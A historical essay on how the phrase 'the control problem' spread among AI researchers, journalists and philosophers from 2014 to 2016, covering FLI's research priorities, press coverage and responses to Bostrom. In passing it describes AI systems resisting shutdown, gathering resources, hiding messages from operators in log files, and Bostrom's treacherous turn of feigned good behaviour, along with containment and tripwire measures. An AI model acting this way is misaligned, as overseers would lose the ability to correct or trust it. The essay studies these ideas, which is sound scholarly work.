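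Verification and validity are easy to confuse, so the paper includes a more formal account of the difference. A verification theorem has the form "if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the system's behaviour satisfies requirements ψ". Even if the proof is correct, the system may do harm because φ is false in the real world, as when a car that its makers have proved safe on dry roads is driven on ice, or because ψ is wrong, as it is for the vacuum cleaner. Nobody can prove that ψ is right, because there is no separate formal definition of "beneficial" or "desirable" to check it against.

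The long-term part of the paper covers systems that might surpass people at most cognitive tasks, under the same four headings. The distinctive problem under verification is a machine that rewrites itself, perhaps many times. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark cite I. J. Good's paper on the ultraintelligent machine only for the idea of self-improvement, not for his remark about keeping the machine under control. One obstacle is Gödel's incompleteness theorem, a result in logic that prevents a sufficiently powerful formal system from being used in the obvious way to verify another system much like it.

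Under validity, the main difficulty is that nobody can write down all of people's preferences. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark imagine turning an entire body of law into a utility function. Even a literal translation would be far beyond anyone's ability, and it would be unsatisfactory, because lawmakers expect people to interpret the law flexibly, case by case. This difficulty makes it hard to do what the paper calls "aligning" a powerful system's values with people's own. The paper puts the word in quotation marks and cites two MIRI technical reports after it.

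Training a machine by reward has a different weakness, because a capable machine might take over the reward signal. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark suggest research on systems that learn their values while they run, for example through inverse reinforcement learning.

Long-term security includes protection against the AI itself. If researchers do not solve the problems of validity and control, it may be useful to build "containers" for systems that could behave badly in a less restricted setting.

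### Two sections headed "Control"

The two-paragraph short-term section on control covers systems that could hurt people if they failed, especially vehicles and weapons, and doesn't discuss superintelligence. For such systems, it may be desirable to keep "some form of meaningful human control". A person might be "in the loop", which usually means the machine needs permission before it acts, or "on the loop", which means the machine acts alone while someone supervises it and can step in. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark suggest automated cars as a place to test ways of handing control from the machine to the driver and back. They also propose research on which decisions most need human judgment, since human time and attention are limited.

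The phrase "meaningful human control" came from the debate about autonomous weapons. Elsewhere in the paper, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark ask how to define it for weapons, and they cite work by Heather Roff, a scholar of the subject who had commented on their draft. In the section on control, they cite a 2014 report by the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research. Since they also use the phrase to define the heading "Control" as a whole, the heading had a source independent of Bostrom's book.

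The long-term section uses "meaningful human control" again, this time for very general and capable systems. Some writers, including Bostrom, had argued that such systems would tend to become hard to control even if nobody had given them hostile goals. A machine that always chooses the action that best completes its task cannot complete it if someone switches the machine off, gives it a different job or changes how it makes decisions, so avoiding these becomes a natural subgoal. For example, a much more intelligent robot vacuum cleaner might hide from its owner because it could not collect dirt if it were switched off.

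A corrigible system is one that does not resist in this way. MIRI researchers and Stuart Armstrong of FHI had used the term in a workshop paper, and Russell, Dewey and Tegmark considered the topic useful and tractable. One possibility was a utility function that gives the machine no reason to avoid shutdown.

Gathering resources is another natural subgoal, because information, safety from disruption and freedom of action help with almost any task. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark suggest three ways to study it:

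- Researchers could design goals that are limited in scope.
- They could examine the effect of steep discounting, in which a machine cares much less about the distant future than about the present. Such a machine might have less reason to accumulate resources for later.
- They could also experiment with simple systems that already show the behaviour.

At the end of the section, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark discuss the intelligence explosion and quote two earlier projects, the 2009 AAAI panel and Stanford's One-Hundred Year Study of Artificial Intelligence. Horvitz's 2014 white paper for the study lists "Loss of Control of AI systems" as a subject to investigate. He describes a concern that people "could one day lose control of AI systems" if superintelligent machines emerged and acted against human wishes. He asks whether this is possible, how it might happen, and what research would help people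 understand and prevent it.

Horvitz had also co-chaired the AAAI panel, so he was closely involved in both of the institutional projects that the section quotes. AAAI's concern with "loss of human control" went back to 2008, six years before Bostrom's book. Horvitz's wording at Stanford was less sceptical than the panel's. But in both projects "control" was something people already had and might lose, which is different from the control problem as Bostrom defined it.

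### Where Bostrom's control problem fits

Russell, Dewey and Tegmark cite *Superintelligence* six times in the January paper, twice under validity, once under security, and three times under control. Bostrom's methods are similarly spread across the headings, and some appear only in FLI's survey.

| Part of Bostrom's control problem | Heading | What researchers would study |
|---|---|---|
| Boxing | Security | "Containers" for systems that might behave badly |
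| Tripwires | Security | Ways to detect anomalies and check automatically for weak points |
| Stunting | Security (survey only) | Whether to restrict what a contained AI knows |
| Incentives | Control (survey only) | Steep discounting as an "incentives control method" for an AI that people do not trust |
| Direct specification | Validity | Whether anyone can state people's preferences explicitly |
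| Indirect normativity | Validity | Ways to specify goals indirectly |
| Value learning | Validity | Systems that infer what people want from what they do |
| Domesticity | Control | "Domestic" goals with a limited scope |
| Augmentation | Forecasting (survey only) | Safe superintelligences made by modifying software copies of human brains |
| A machine's reasons to resist shutdown and gather resources | Control | Corrigible systems, and the conditions under which gathering resources is the best strategy |

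Domesticity is the only one of Bostrom's eight methods that the priorities paper places under "Control". Corrigibility, the section's best-developed topic, is not on his list, although it would count as motivation selection because it concerns the machine's goals. Bostrom had used "control" for the whole problem, but Russell, Dewey and Tegmark used it for one part. Their word for the whole was "robust", which they explained by repeating the letter's line that AI systems "must do what we want them to do". This is close to Bostrom's definition of the control problem, but it applies to any AI system, not only a superintelligence.

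The FLI documents discuss methods of confining an AI, which the phrase "control problem" tends to suggest, under "Security". The survey has several pages on these methods, covering software, hardware and the people who operate the machine. Its questions include whether an AI could hide information from its operators by mixing invisible characters into its log files, and how to dispose safely of the hardware after a confined AI has been shut down.

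On the human side, they suggest more boxed-AI experiments like Yudkowsky's. They also propose psychological screening for operators, false alarms to test how operators act under pressure, and a login that requires two people. Some of these precautions guard against disloyal or careless staff, a risk that Bostrom only sometimes counted as part of the control problem.

The two uses of "control" also differ in when people exercise it. Bostrom's control can be complete before anyone switches the machine on, as it is for a "sovereign" that has the goals its builders intended. Under the FLI definitions, such a machine would satisfy validity, but people would have no control over it "after it begins to operate" if they could not stop it. The FLI question "can I fix it?" also assumes a second chance, which Bostrom thought people probably would not get. Work on corrigible systems is an attempt to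 provide that chance by building a machine that will let people correct their mistakes.

However, the paper also uses "control" more broadly. After quoting Horvitz on loss of control, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark write that research in this area could include any of their long-term priorities. In this passage on superintelligence, the fourth heading covers the other three as well, and "control" is almost as broad as in Bostrom's book.

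### Which phrases the documents use

The phrase "the control problem" does not appear in the letter or in any of the three versions of the priorities paper. The closest wording is "the problems of validity and control", in the passage on containers, where control is one of two problems. "Friendly AI" is also missing from the body of all three versions. "Friendly" appears only in the reference list, in the title of Tegmark's paper *Friendly Artificial Intelligence: the Physics Challenge*.

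The drafters must have known both names. Dewey worked at Bostrom's institute, all three signed a paper that repeatedly cites Bostrom's book, and Tegmark had just used "Friendly" in a title. They do not explain why they left the names out, but one likely reason is that they were writing for AI researchers, many of whom did not think of their work as dangerous. By the end of the year, Russell and colleagues had added that some people called their agenda "anti-AI", and that they "vigorously contest this characterization". A paper about "the control problem" would have been more likely to draw this complaint than one about "robust and beneficial" AI.

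All three versions used the language of alignment, but the wording was not yet fixed. In January, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark ended the paper with the hope that AI would remain "robust and beneficial, and aligned with human interests". CSER had used the phrase "aligned with human interests" when it introduced the research priorities on 11 January. The later versions omit the phrase from the conclusion and include the reply to the "anti-AI" charge there instead.

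The *AI Magazine* version dropped the quotation marks around "aligning" in the section on validity. It also dropped them around "cyberlaw" and "containers", which suggests that a copy editor removed them, so the change doesn't show that "aligning" had become an ordinary word by then. The version that Russell and colleagues posted in 2016 still had quotation marks around all three words.

The longer survey, by contrast, uses both of the older names. "Friendly AI" appears in the section on validity, in a discussion of whether a machine would keep its goals as it improved itself. The survey calls this a prerequisite for "the 'friendly AI' vision" and cites Yudkowsky's 2001 work. Its example is a friendly AI whose programmers want it to maximize the number of people whose souls go to heaven. The AI at first encourages compassion and churchgoing, but then it learns enough about human consciousness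 to conclude that there are no souls, and its goal no longer refers to anything. As in Bostrom's book, "friendly AI" names one approach and a machine with good goals, not the field as a whole.

"The control problem" appears in the survey's section on control. The compilers summarize an argument, which they credit to a 2008 chapter by Yudkowsky, that "the general AI control problem" changes in an essential way when machines pass from below human intelligence to above it. A safeguard that works in experiments on weaker machines might fail on a stronger one. The compilers conclude that people should not judge "potential solutions to the control problem" by experiments alone, and should have compelling deductive arguments before they experiment.

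In that passage the phrase seems to have Bostrom's broad meaning, since a change of this kind would affect a machine's goals as much as its off-switch. But a few pages earlier, the compilers had treated "the control and validity problems" as separate. In the survey's acknowledgements they thank Bostrom for his "excellent and seminal book", so they may well have taken the phrase in its broad sense from him, but they did not use it as the name of their subject. Applicants who read the survey for ideas would have found "the control problem" in only one paragraph, on page 21 of 34, under a heading in which "control" had a narrower meaning.

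## What newspapers and magazines called it, 2014–2016

On 14 July 2016 the Financial Times published Thornhill's *Artificial intelligence: can we control it?* (2016), a profile of Bostrom. Thornhill, the paper's innovation editor, wrote that there was a growing discussion about the "control problem", "as Bostrom calls it". He still put the phrase in quotation marks and attributed it to Bostrom, even though *Superintelligence* had been out for two years and had reached the New York Times bestseller list.

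He used the phrase twice more, again in quotation marks when describing critics who thought the problem would be easy to solve or might never arise, and without them near the end, when saying what Bostrom's staff were working on. Journalists often credit a specialist's term once and then use it freely, so the missing quotation marks don't show that the phrase had become ordinary English.

In the Financial Times, Thornhill explained the control problem as the question of how to "ensure that computers do not acquire a mind of their own" and so threaten human existence. He then turned to Asimov's laws of robotics. Bostrom had used the term for a rather different problem, since his typical machine does harm by pursuing exactly the goal its makers gave it.

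### Ten items from the press and the stage

Nobody seems to have published a count of how often newspapers used the phrase, so the best evidence is a sample. Three more of the items in it are about Bostrom or his book. Khatchadourian (2015), in *The Doomsday Invention*, profiled him at length for the New Yorker. The journalist James Pallister interviewed him for an article that the Oxford Martin School, FHI's parent body, keeps on its website. The article has no date. Bostrom says in it that only about six people in the world were working on the problem, so it probably came out before FLI's grants of 2015. The American magazine Reason reviewed the book when it was new, in *Will Superintelligent Machines Destroy Humanity?*

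Two items are TED talks, short lectures watched mostly online. Bostrom gave *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?* in 2015, and the subtitling site Amara has a transcript. Sam Harris, a neuroscientist and popular author, gave *Can we build AI without losing control over it?* in June 2016.

The remaining items are warnings from famous people and the headlines that followed. The physicist Stephen Hawking wrote *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence* for the Independent with Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and the physicist Frank Wilczek. A timeline on a University of Nottingham blog dates it to 1 May 2014, two months before Bostrom's book. Elon Musk recommended the book on Twitter that August, and Hawking gave the BBC his own warning. Shermer's *Apocalypse A.I.* quotes both remarks and dates them to 2014. The last item is a set of nine headlines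 about FLI's open letter, from January and early February 2015.

| Date | Item | Uses of the phrase | Whose voice, and how | Other wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2014 | Hawking and three co-authors, the Independent | None | – | Whether AI "can be controlled at all"; "singularity" |
| August 2014 | Musk's tweet | None | – | "More dangerous than nukes" |
| 2014 | Hawking to the BBC | None | – | "The end of the human race" |
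| About late 2014 | Reason, book review | None | – | "Capability control methods"; "motivation selection" |
| About 2014–2015 | Pallister's interview, Oxford Martin School site | Four | The journalist's; twice with quotation marks around "control" alone | "Aligned with human interests" |
| January–February 2015 | Nine headlines on the open letter | None | – | "Pitfalls"; "dangers"; "safety" |
| 2015 | Bostrom's TED talk, Amara transcript | Three | Bostrom's own | "Value-loading" |
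| November 2015 | Khatchadourian, the New Yorker | One | The journalist's, in quotation marks, as Bostrom's worry | "A.I. safety", also in quotation marks |
| June 2016 | Harris, title of TED talk | None | – | "Losing control" |
| July 2016 | Thornhill, the Financial Times | Three | The journalist's; twice in quotation marks, once credited to Bostrom by name | "Existential threats" |

The phrase appears in four of the ten items. Bostrom is the speaker in one, and the other three are articles by journalists who had interviewed him.

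The sample also leans heavily towards him. FHI kept a copy of the Financial Times profile on its website, and the Oxford Martin School did the same with Pallister's interview. Institutes tend to keep articles about their own people, so the phrase was probably rarer than four in ten in the press as a whole.

Reason's reviewer came closest to using the phrase "the control problem" but didn't use it. The reviewer had plainly read chapter 9, because the review uses Bostrom's labels for both classes of method and explains boxing, rewriting a machine's goals in advance, and starting from a human brain. After quoting I. J. Good on keeping an ultraintelligent machine under control, the reviewer says Bostrom tackles the issue of "how to maintain that control", where the chapter's title, "The control problem", would have fitted.

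### What journalists took the phrase to mean

Although "the control problem" can sound like a name for containment, the journalists who used the phrase did not read it that way.

Khatchadourian defined the control problem as "insuring that a superintelligent machine does what humans want it to do", which is close to Bostrom's own definition and just as broad. Pallister explained it by saying that it is much easier to build an artificial intelligence than to build one that "respects what humans hold dear". He then cited Bostrom's remark that powerful machines would not have "human-friendly goals" by default. Both explanations are about the machine's goals or behavior. Thornhill's explanation is muddled, but it is also about the machine's mind rather than how to confine it.

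They had probably all taken this from Bostrom in person, since he was giving the same account on stage. In his TED talk he again rejected confinement as a lasting answer. He wanted a machine that would be safe even if it escaped, because "it shares our values". He did not say "the control problem" until near the end, when he said it three times within half a minute. He didn't define it, so listeners would have had to work out that he meant the difficulty of making a superintelligence safe, on top of that of making one at all.

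The New Yorker profile is the most useful evidence of how familiar the phrase was, because Khatchadourian had several names to choose from and plenty of space. He used "control problem" once in some forty printed pages, including illustrations. In his account of FLI's conference in Puerto Rico, he described some of the guests as members of the "A.I. safety" community, "for lack of a better term". He later wrote of grants for research on A.I. safety without quotation marks or qualification. If he regarded either phrase as the name of a field, it was "A.I. safety". Conn (2015), in *From The New Yorker*, an item on FLI's site about the profile, likewise called Bostrom a leading advocate for "AI safety".

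Unlike the other journalists, Pallister used the phrase as the name of a line of work that people could join and fund. He wrote that Daniel Dewey had left Google for the chance to deal with "the AI control problem", and that Jaan Tallinn had put millions into research on it. Even so, he twice put quotation marks around the word "control", as if readers might find it odd.

### Famous warnings

Far more people must have heard of AI risk from Hawking and Musk than from profiles of Bostrom, but neither man used Bostrom's phrase "the control problem" in the remarks that newspapers repeated most.

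The Hollywood film *Transcendence*, starring Johnny Depp, prompted the Independent article. Hawking and his co-authors wrote that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction would be a mistake, and "potentially our worst mistake in history". They first discussed job losses and weapons that choose their own targets, then imagined machines that could outsmart financial markets and manipulate human leaders. In the short term, they wrote, the effect of AI depends on who controls it, but "the long-term impact depends on whether it can be controlled at all."

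That sentence exactly expresses the question behind Bostrom's phrase, "the control problem." The four authors did not need his book to write it, but it may not have been independent of him, since they named his institute, FHI, among the few doing serious work on the subject, along with MIRI, FLI and Cambridge's CSER.

Reporters simplified the article. The technology site TechRadar's *Stephen Hawking warns of a future where Siri is in control* reduced it to a phone assistant taking over. The title uses "control" as Turing did in 1951, to mean control by machines, a sense familiar to anyone who has seen a film about robots.

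Musk's tweet in August 2014 brought Bostrom more attention than any review. Musk called the book "worth reading" and AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". Khatchadourian quoted him a year later, and Thornhill two years later. Musk's followers learned the book's title, "Superintelligence", from the tweet. Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, also recommended the book and used Bostrom's term when he said he was "in the camp that is concerned about super intelligence". Hawking told the BBC that "full artificial intelligence" could end the human race.

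The phrase "existential threat" did pass from the existential-risk institutes into general use in these months. A Guardian headline of 2014 gave Musk's view as "Artificial intelligence is our biggest existential threat". That December, the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) opened by saying that Musk, Hawking and Bostrom's book had the media "buzzing" with concern about "an existential threat to humanity". Shermer used the phrase in his subtitle. Thornhill wrote of "existential threats" without quotation marks or attribution, in the same article where he credited "control problem" to Bostrom. A headline writer could expect readers to understand "existential threat" at sight, but none of the ten items showed "the control problem" to be that familiar.

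### The headlines of January 2015

FLI's open letter could have helped spread the phrase, since it had an attached section on control and signatories as famous as Hawking and Musk. Within about three weeks, the Guardian, the Independent, the Financial Times, the BBC, the Telegraph, Canada's CBC, New Scientist, Wired and Bloomberg had run stories on it.

None of their nine headlines contains the word "control". The Guardian had experts calling for research to avoid "pitfalls", a word from the letter, and the Independent wrote of "dangers". CBC wrote that AI "must turn focus to safety". The BBC came closest with "Experts pledge to rein in AI research", but reining in research is different from controlling machines, and the signatories had made no such pledge and had in fact asked for more research.

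Headlines are a crude test, since a reporter might have mentioned control further down. But they show which words editors thought general readers would understand, and in January 2015 those words were about danger and safety. Part of the reason must be that the letter's mild wording gave reporters no alarming phrase to repeat.

The editors also named Hawking, Musk or both in four of the nine headlines but no AI researcher in any of them, although leading people in the field had signed first.

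### Two studies of the coverage

Fast and Horvitz (2016), in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, made the only measurement that bears directly on talk of control. They collected every New York Times article from January 1986 to May 2016, more than three million, and kept the paragraphs that contained "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot", just over 8,000 of them. Three paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, rated how relevant each paragraph was to AI and how optimistic or pessimistic it was, and marked any of fifteen hopes and concerns they found in it.

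One of the concerns was "loss of control", which Fast and Horvitz defined as "Humans lose control of powerful AI systems". Their examples were Skynet (the murderous network in the *Terminator* series) and the film *Ex Machina*. An article counted as expressing the concern if even one worker had ticked it for one paragraph. They then calculated what share of the newspaper's articles about AI expressed it each year.

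By the end of the period that share was more than three times what it had been in the 1980s. Because coverage of AI had also grown sharply since late 2009, the number of such articles rose even faster. Coverage as a whole stayed optimistic, with optimistic articles outnumbering pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the thirty years. Hope for AI in medicine grew along with fear of losing control.

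The trend rests on only 231 mentions of loss of control in thirty years, fewer than eight a year on average. The one-vote rule also let in some errors. When Fast and Horvitz checked it on a different concern, military uses of AI, about 19 per cent of the paragraphs that one worker had ticked did not express the concern. Requiring two votes removed the errors but also lost 41 per cent of the genuine cases, too many when there were so few to begin with. If loss of control was about as hard to judge, some 40 of the 231 mentions are mistakes. Such errors would not produce a rising trend unless they became more common over time, and nothing suggests that they did.

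Fast and Horvitz also looked for the same trend outside the newspaper. They trained a simple classifier, a program that sorts text by the words in it, on the labelled paragraphs and ran it on every Reddit post from 2010 to 2015 that mentioned "artificial intelligence". In a test, about 80 per cent of the posts it picked out were correct. The concern followed much the same course on Reddit as in the New York Times. Reddit's users don't represent the general public, but the newspaper's editors don't choose what they post, so the result makes it less likely that the trend was limited to one newspaper.

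All this is evidence about a theme, since a worker would have ticked "loss of control" for a paragraph about robots that turn on their makers whether or not the journalist had written the word "control". Fast and Horvitz chose the label, and their list was inspired by two of Horvitz's earlier projects, the AAAI panel and Stanford's One Hundred Year Study. To illustrate the fear, they chose a 2009 article in which computer scientists debate limits on research that might lead to "loss of human control" over computer systems. The article is almost certainly a report on the AAAI panel, and it appeared five years before *Superintelligence*.

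Searching the same archive of three million articles for "control problem" might show how far the phrase spread. The search would take little effort, though someone would have to discard articles that use the phrase for other subjects, such as guns, rats and birth rates. Fast and Horvitz had no reason to run it, because they were studying people's fears rather than the names for them. Later writers have also focused on the fears. *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), for example, cites their study for a rise in concerns about what it calls "control loss".

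Galanos (2019), in *Exploring expanding expertise*, traces public statements about AI as an existential threat from 2014 to 2018 and follows them into policy documents in the European Union, Britain and the United States. The study is a chronology and does not count words. Galanos calls the speakers "expanding experts", people with real authority in one field who make claims about another, and a later summary by Galanos names Hawking and Musk as the leading cases. Galanos's main complaint is that experts on AI itself were largely absent from these debates.

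The headlines of January 2015 fit that complaint rather well, because they named famous people and no AI researchers. The Independent article fits it less well, because Russell co-wrote it. But TechRadar named only Hawking in its headline, so readers could still overlook an AI expert who took part in the debate.

A study like this can explain how a warning in a tweet or a BBC interview reached a government committee. It also gives a reason the phrase "the control problem" did not reach the committee with it. The people newspapers quoted most had read Bostrom, or at least recommended him, but they described the danger in their own words.

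### Control in the headline, without the phrase

By 2016 "control" was a natural word for a headline about AI risk. Harris's title is the best-known example, and his talk has about 6.2 million views on TED's page. Davey (2016) described the talk on FLI's site that October in *Sam Harris TED Talk*, writing of "the threat of uncontrolled artificial intelligence". Thornhill's headline came a few weeks after Harris spoke.

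Both titles raise the question of whether people can control AI, as Elektor's headline did in 2013. None of the three presupposes a known thing called the control problem. The question occurs naturally, in ordinary English, to anyone who imagines a machine cleverer than its owner.

The question of control comes up twice in Khatchadourian's last scene at the Royal Society. An audience member told Bostrom that people cannot even control basic computer worms. Afterwards Khatchadourian asked Geoffrey Hinton, who then worked at Google, whether people could control an AI. Hinton described the control problem without naming it. "That is like asking if a child can control his parents," he said. He added that a baby can control its mother because biology has built her that way, but that less intelligent things have a poor record of controlling more intelligent ones.

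The press therefore spread talk of controlling AI much more than it spread the phrase "the control problem". Bostrom's book must have increased that talk, if only by giving journalists a reason to write about the subject. But the talk also had other sources, including AAAI's panel and decades of films, and it would probably have grown with the coverage of AI whatever Bostrom had called his ninth chapter. The phrase itself came only from Bostrom, and it reached print when journalists interviewed him and reported what he said.

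### Did "Friendly AI" have any press to lose?

None of the ten items uses the term "Friendly AI". The word "friendly" appears in Pallister's quotation about "human-friendly goals" and in Reason's review, where the reviewer says that the right instructions might lead a machine to bring about "a human-friendly utopia". In the New Yorker it appears only where Horvitz recalls that he was "friendly with Jack Good".

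Journalists left out the term even when they knew of the people who used it. Hawking and his co-authors named MIRI, as did Pallister. Reason's reviewer called Yudkowsky a MIRI "maven", quoted his estimate of how fast a machine might think, and explained his idea of coherent extrapolated volition, but didn't mention the name he had given the whole subject. Khatchadourian described the Singularity Institute's "primary founder" as the author of "a stream of literature on the dangers of A.I.", but didn't give his name or use the term.

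All ten items date from May 2014 or later, so they cannot show directly whether "Friendly AI" had been common in the press before that. The limited earlier coverage suggests it had not. The New York Times and Elektor wrote of control, and the critics in *The New Atlantis* put "friendly" in quotation marks. In Fast and Horvitz's list of hopes and concerns, the closest item to Yudkowsky's subject is the worry that machines will lack ethics.

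"Friendly AI" had appeared mainly on LessWrong, in MIRI's publications, and in a few academic articles and encyclopedia entries. A journalist who used the term would have had to explain that "friendly" did not have its ordinary meaning. Reporters had been using the word "control" for years and did not have to explain it.

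## What scholars and research groups called it, 2014–2016

Philosophers who wrote about *Superintelligence* took up the phrase "the control problem" within weeks. They had learned it from chapter 9, whereas journalists had learned it by interviewing Bostrom. AI researchers mostly wrote about "safety" or "alignment" instead, though many of them knew the book and shared some of its worries. Paul Christiano preferred the word "control" but used it in his own sense.

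### Danaher and Brundage

In *Bostrom on Superintelligence (6)*, posted on 18 August 2014, Danaher capitalized "Control Problem" and put it in quotation marks. He described it as a problem for engineers, who want a superintelligence to behave in a way "consistent with (perhaps even supportive of) human flourishing". In Bostrom's chapter, the machine only has to carry out its sponsor's goals, so Danaher's version of the control problem was closer to Friendly AI.

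Danaher had written about the subject before, including in a pair of posts called "The golem genie and unfriendly AI". In 2013 he had also described what he called the counterexample problem, which is that every known moral rule leads to a terrible result in some case. A machine that tries to do the most good overall might kill one patient and give the organs to five others. People recoil from this because they share intuitions that a machine may lack. In 2014 Danaher used the same argument against direct specification, the method of writing a machine's values out in code, but he now presented it as part of the control problem.

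*Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015) reviewed Bostrom's book for *Futures*. Brundage praised Bostrom for supplying helpful "terms" but did not adopt "the control problem", writing instead of "AI safety" and, once, of "superintelligence control". His field may explain the choice. Brundage, then at Arizona State University, studied responsible innovation, which is about how societies can steer new technologies. He thought that governing AI more democratically might be important whether or not anyone built a superintelligence, and Bostrom's phrase does not cover that.

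Brundage complained that op-ed writers kept misstating the book. He cited one piece from Gigaom and another from Business Insider, which gave seven reasons why Elon Musk was wrong about killer robots. Such writers typically treated the limits of current AI as enough to dismiss the concern. Brundage replied that highly intelligent systems may be decades away, but that making them safe may still be hard enough to justify starting now. The op-ed writers were rebutting a forecast that Bostrom had not made. Both headlines named Musk, so the writers may have been responding to his tweets more than to the book.

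The researchers Brundage quoted had better objections, all to the intelligence explosion. Bostrom had modelled the growth of a machine's intelligence as the effort put into improving it divided by the difficulty of improving it, with effort rising sharply once the machine could work on itself. Katja Grace, who wrote the posts for the LessWrong reading group on the book, found surprisingly little evidence that funding a technology more heavily makes it progress much faster. The economist Robin Hanson argued that "intelligence" is just a name for being good at many separate mental tasks, so there is no single thing to improve and no obvious way for one project to get far ahead of the rest of the world. Yoshua Bengio suggested that growing complexity might limit AI, as it may limit human minds. If any of them is right, people would have more time to work on the control problem, or might never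 face it in the form Bostrom described.

### Agar's case for not worrying

The philosopher Nicholas Agar accepted Bostrom's name for the problem but rejected his alarm about it. In *Don't Worry about Superintelligence*, Agar (2016) quoted the definition from Bostrom's preface and then used "the control problem" more than a dozen times, without quotation marks. He did not use the phrase in his abstract, where he made the same claim about "the problem of a human-unfriendly superintelligence" that he made about "the control problem" in the body of the article. He apparently expected readers to understand the phrase only after he had defined it.

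Agar began by conceding that if a superintelligence formed the goal of wiping out humanity, people could probably do little to stop it. Bostrom had shown this by taking the machine's side and finding a way around every restraint. But this does not show that progress in AI is likely to produce such a machine.

Agar then distinguished unsolved technical problems that researchers know roughly how to solve from those that nobody knows how to approach. The best electric car in 2015 could travel 435 kilometres on a single charge. Even if nobody could yet build a battery good for 600, designers knew roughly how to get there by continuing their current work. Nobody has a similar idea of how to travel back in time and capture a live Tyrannosaurus, so it would make little sense to start building a cage for one. Agar thought the control problem was like the battery because its solution would come from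 progress in AI, and that delaying AI would therefore delay the solution too.

His reason was that acting is much harder for machines than thinking. Programmers got computers to play chess well long before anyone could build a robot that could walk into an unfamiliar house and make coffee. Agar attributed this to history, since thinking evolved together with acting in animals, whereas people have always used computers as tools and supplied the purposes themselves. IBM's Watson, which beat the best human players of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, could name Christchurch as New Zealand's second-largest city but could not have planned a trip there.

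Agar therefore expected the first machines with goals of their own to be "clumsy agents", with a lot of knowledge but little skill at carrying out plans. Their clumsiness would make bad goals easy to detect. If a system that analyses data about cancer formed the goal of causing cancer, for example, it would start advising people to smoke and use sunbeds, and somebody would notice. Its programmers could then rewrite the offending code. By repeating this as the machines became more capable, people could give them a moral education, much as Turing had proposed teaching a machine like a child. Well-behaved machines would also help to restrain the occasional bad one.

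Agar accepted that this would leave some risk. He compared it to the risk of a morning jog, which slightly raises a healthy person's chance of a heart attack that day but is still worth it. He thought the risk from AI was worth taking because machine learning could find patterns in cancers too varied for doctors to work out unaided.

The best reply uses Bostrom's treacherous turn, in which a machine that behaved well only because it was weak changes its behaviour. Agar's bad machines are all too clumsy to hide their goals. But there may be a machine, between the clumsy one and the sophisticated one, that can predict that its programmers will rewrite any goal they dislike. It would have a reason to behave as if its goals were good, and the programmers would find nothing to correct. Agar could answer that they would have fixed its goals by then. But they would have been judging by its behaviour,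 and he gives them no way to tell whether they had changed its goals or only its behaviour.

The comparison with batteries has a similar weakness. Designers can measure their progress on a car's range by driving the car until it stops, but nobody had an equally simple test for a machine's goals. His point about delay is also a stronger objection to halting all AI research than to Bostrom's recommendation, which, at least as Brundage reported it, was to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones. People who followed that advice would put more work into the control problem.

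Agar's argument is more convincing if machines become capable agents slowly, over many generations that people can inspect. If they become capable in one quick jump, people would have few chances to correct anything.

His solution relies mainly on shaping machines' goals, with other machines restraining any that turn out badly, so he did not treat "the control problem" as mainly a matter of confinement either. He also kept the older vocabulary, writing throughout of "human-friendly" and "human-unfriendly" machines, with a lowercase *f* and a prefix that made the meaning clear to newcomers. His article appeared in a journal published by IEET, the technology-ethics think tank whose website also carried Danaher's commentary. Two of the clearest adopters of the phrase were therefore writing for much the same small readership.

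### Glossaries, a reading group and Wikipedia

AI Impacts, the research project Grace led, compiled an undated *Glossary of AI Risk Terminology and common AI terms*. It describes each of three methods (direct specification, domesticity and indirect normativity) as "an approach to the control problem". The glossary has no entry for the control problem itself, so its compilers must have assumed that readers knew the phrase or could look it up in Bostrom. Its nearest thing to a definition is the entry for "second principal-agent problem", described as the problem of a developer who wants an AI to fulfil the developer's wishes.

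All three methods shape a machine's goals. For boxing and stunting, which limit what the machine can do, the compilers wrote "a control method" instead. One might expect the reverse if they had thought of the control problem as mainly about restricting the machine. The glossary has no entry for "Friendly AI". However, about thirty of its entries cite page numbers in *Superintelligence*, so it is largely a glossary of the book and can't show that people used "the control problem" much outside it.

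Members of the LessWrong reading group mixed old and new terms. In the chapter 9 discussion, one participant asked whether a machine could read books like Bostrom's, understand "Friendliness" or "motivational alignment", and then be friendly or aligned. The participant also suggested reserving the term "friendly AI" for the work people would still have to do themselves after handing as much as possible to the machine. That would have made Friendly AI one part of a larger problem, as it is in Bostrom's book.

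Wikipedia had an article called "Friendly artificial intelligence" in 2014 and later added one called "AI control problem." Editors were probably working on the second article by June 2016, because several references in a surviving copy have access dates from the middle of that month. This is only a guess, since they could have brought the references over from an older article. The copy, Encyclopedia's *AI-Control Problem* (2022), defines the subject as "the hypothetical puzzle" of how to build a superintelligent agent that helps its creators without accidentally building one that harms them.

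The editors divided the solutions into "capability control" and "motivational control" (the older Oxford label), so they counted shaping a machine's goals as a kind of control. They also mentioned that some scholars expected the solutions, under the name "AI safety engineering", to be useful for ordinary AI systems.

### Researchers who kept the word "control"

Daniel Dewey, who had helped draft FLI's research priorities, extended Bostrom's phrase to "the superintelligence control problem". On 23 November 2015, Conn posted part of an essay by Dewey on FLI's website under the title *The Superintelligence Control Problem* (Conn, 2015). MIRI had recommended the essay in its newsletter that month. Dewey argued that a superintelligent system not deliberately built to respect human values might find plans with harmful side effects, such as taking resources that people need. He defined the superintelligence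 control problem as "the problem of understanding and managing these risks".

Dewey deliberately left some dangers out of the control problem, such as an oppressive government using superintelligent machines for violence or the economy adjusting badly to them. He thought both were worth studying but more like existing problems with autonomous weapons and unemployment.

Ten months earlier, Dewey and his co-authors had written a paper for AI researchers without using the phrase "the control problem". In November he put the phrase in the title of a piece for people who already followed the subject. He evidently used different names for different readers. The added word in the title also made clear to newcomers which kind of control he meant.

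Paul Christiano, a computer scientist then at Berkeley, called his blog *AI Control*. On an index page titled *Paul Christiano's AI control blog*, last revised in February 2016, he described it as "speculations on the design of safe, efficient AI systems" and noted that a grant from FLI supported it. He had not settled on one word, though. His list of posts includes "Scalable AI control", "Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem" and "The steering problem".

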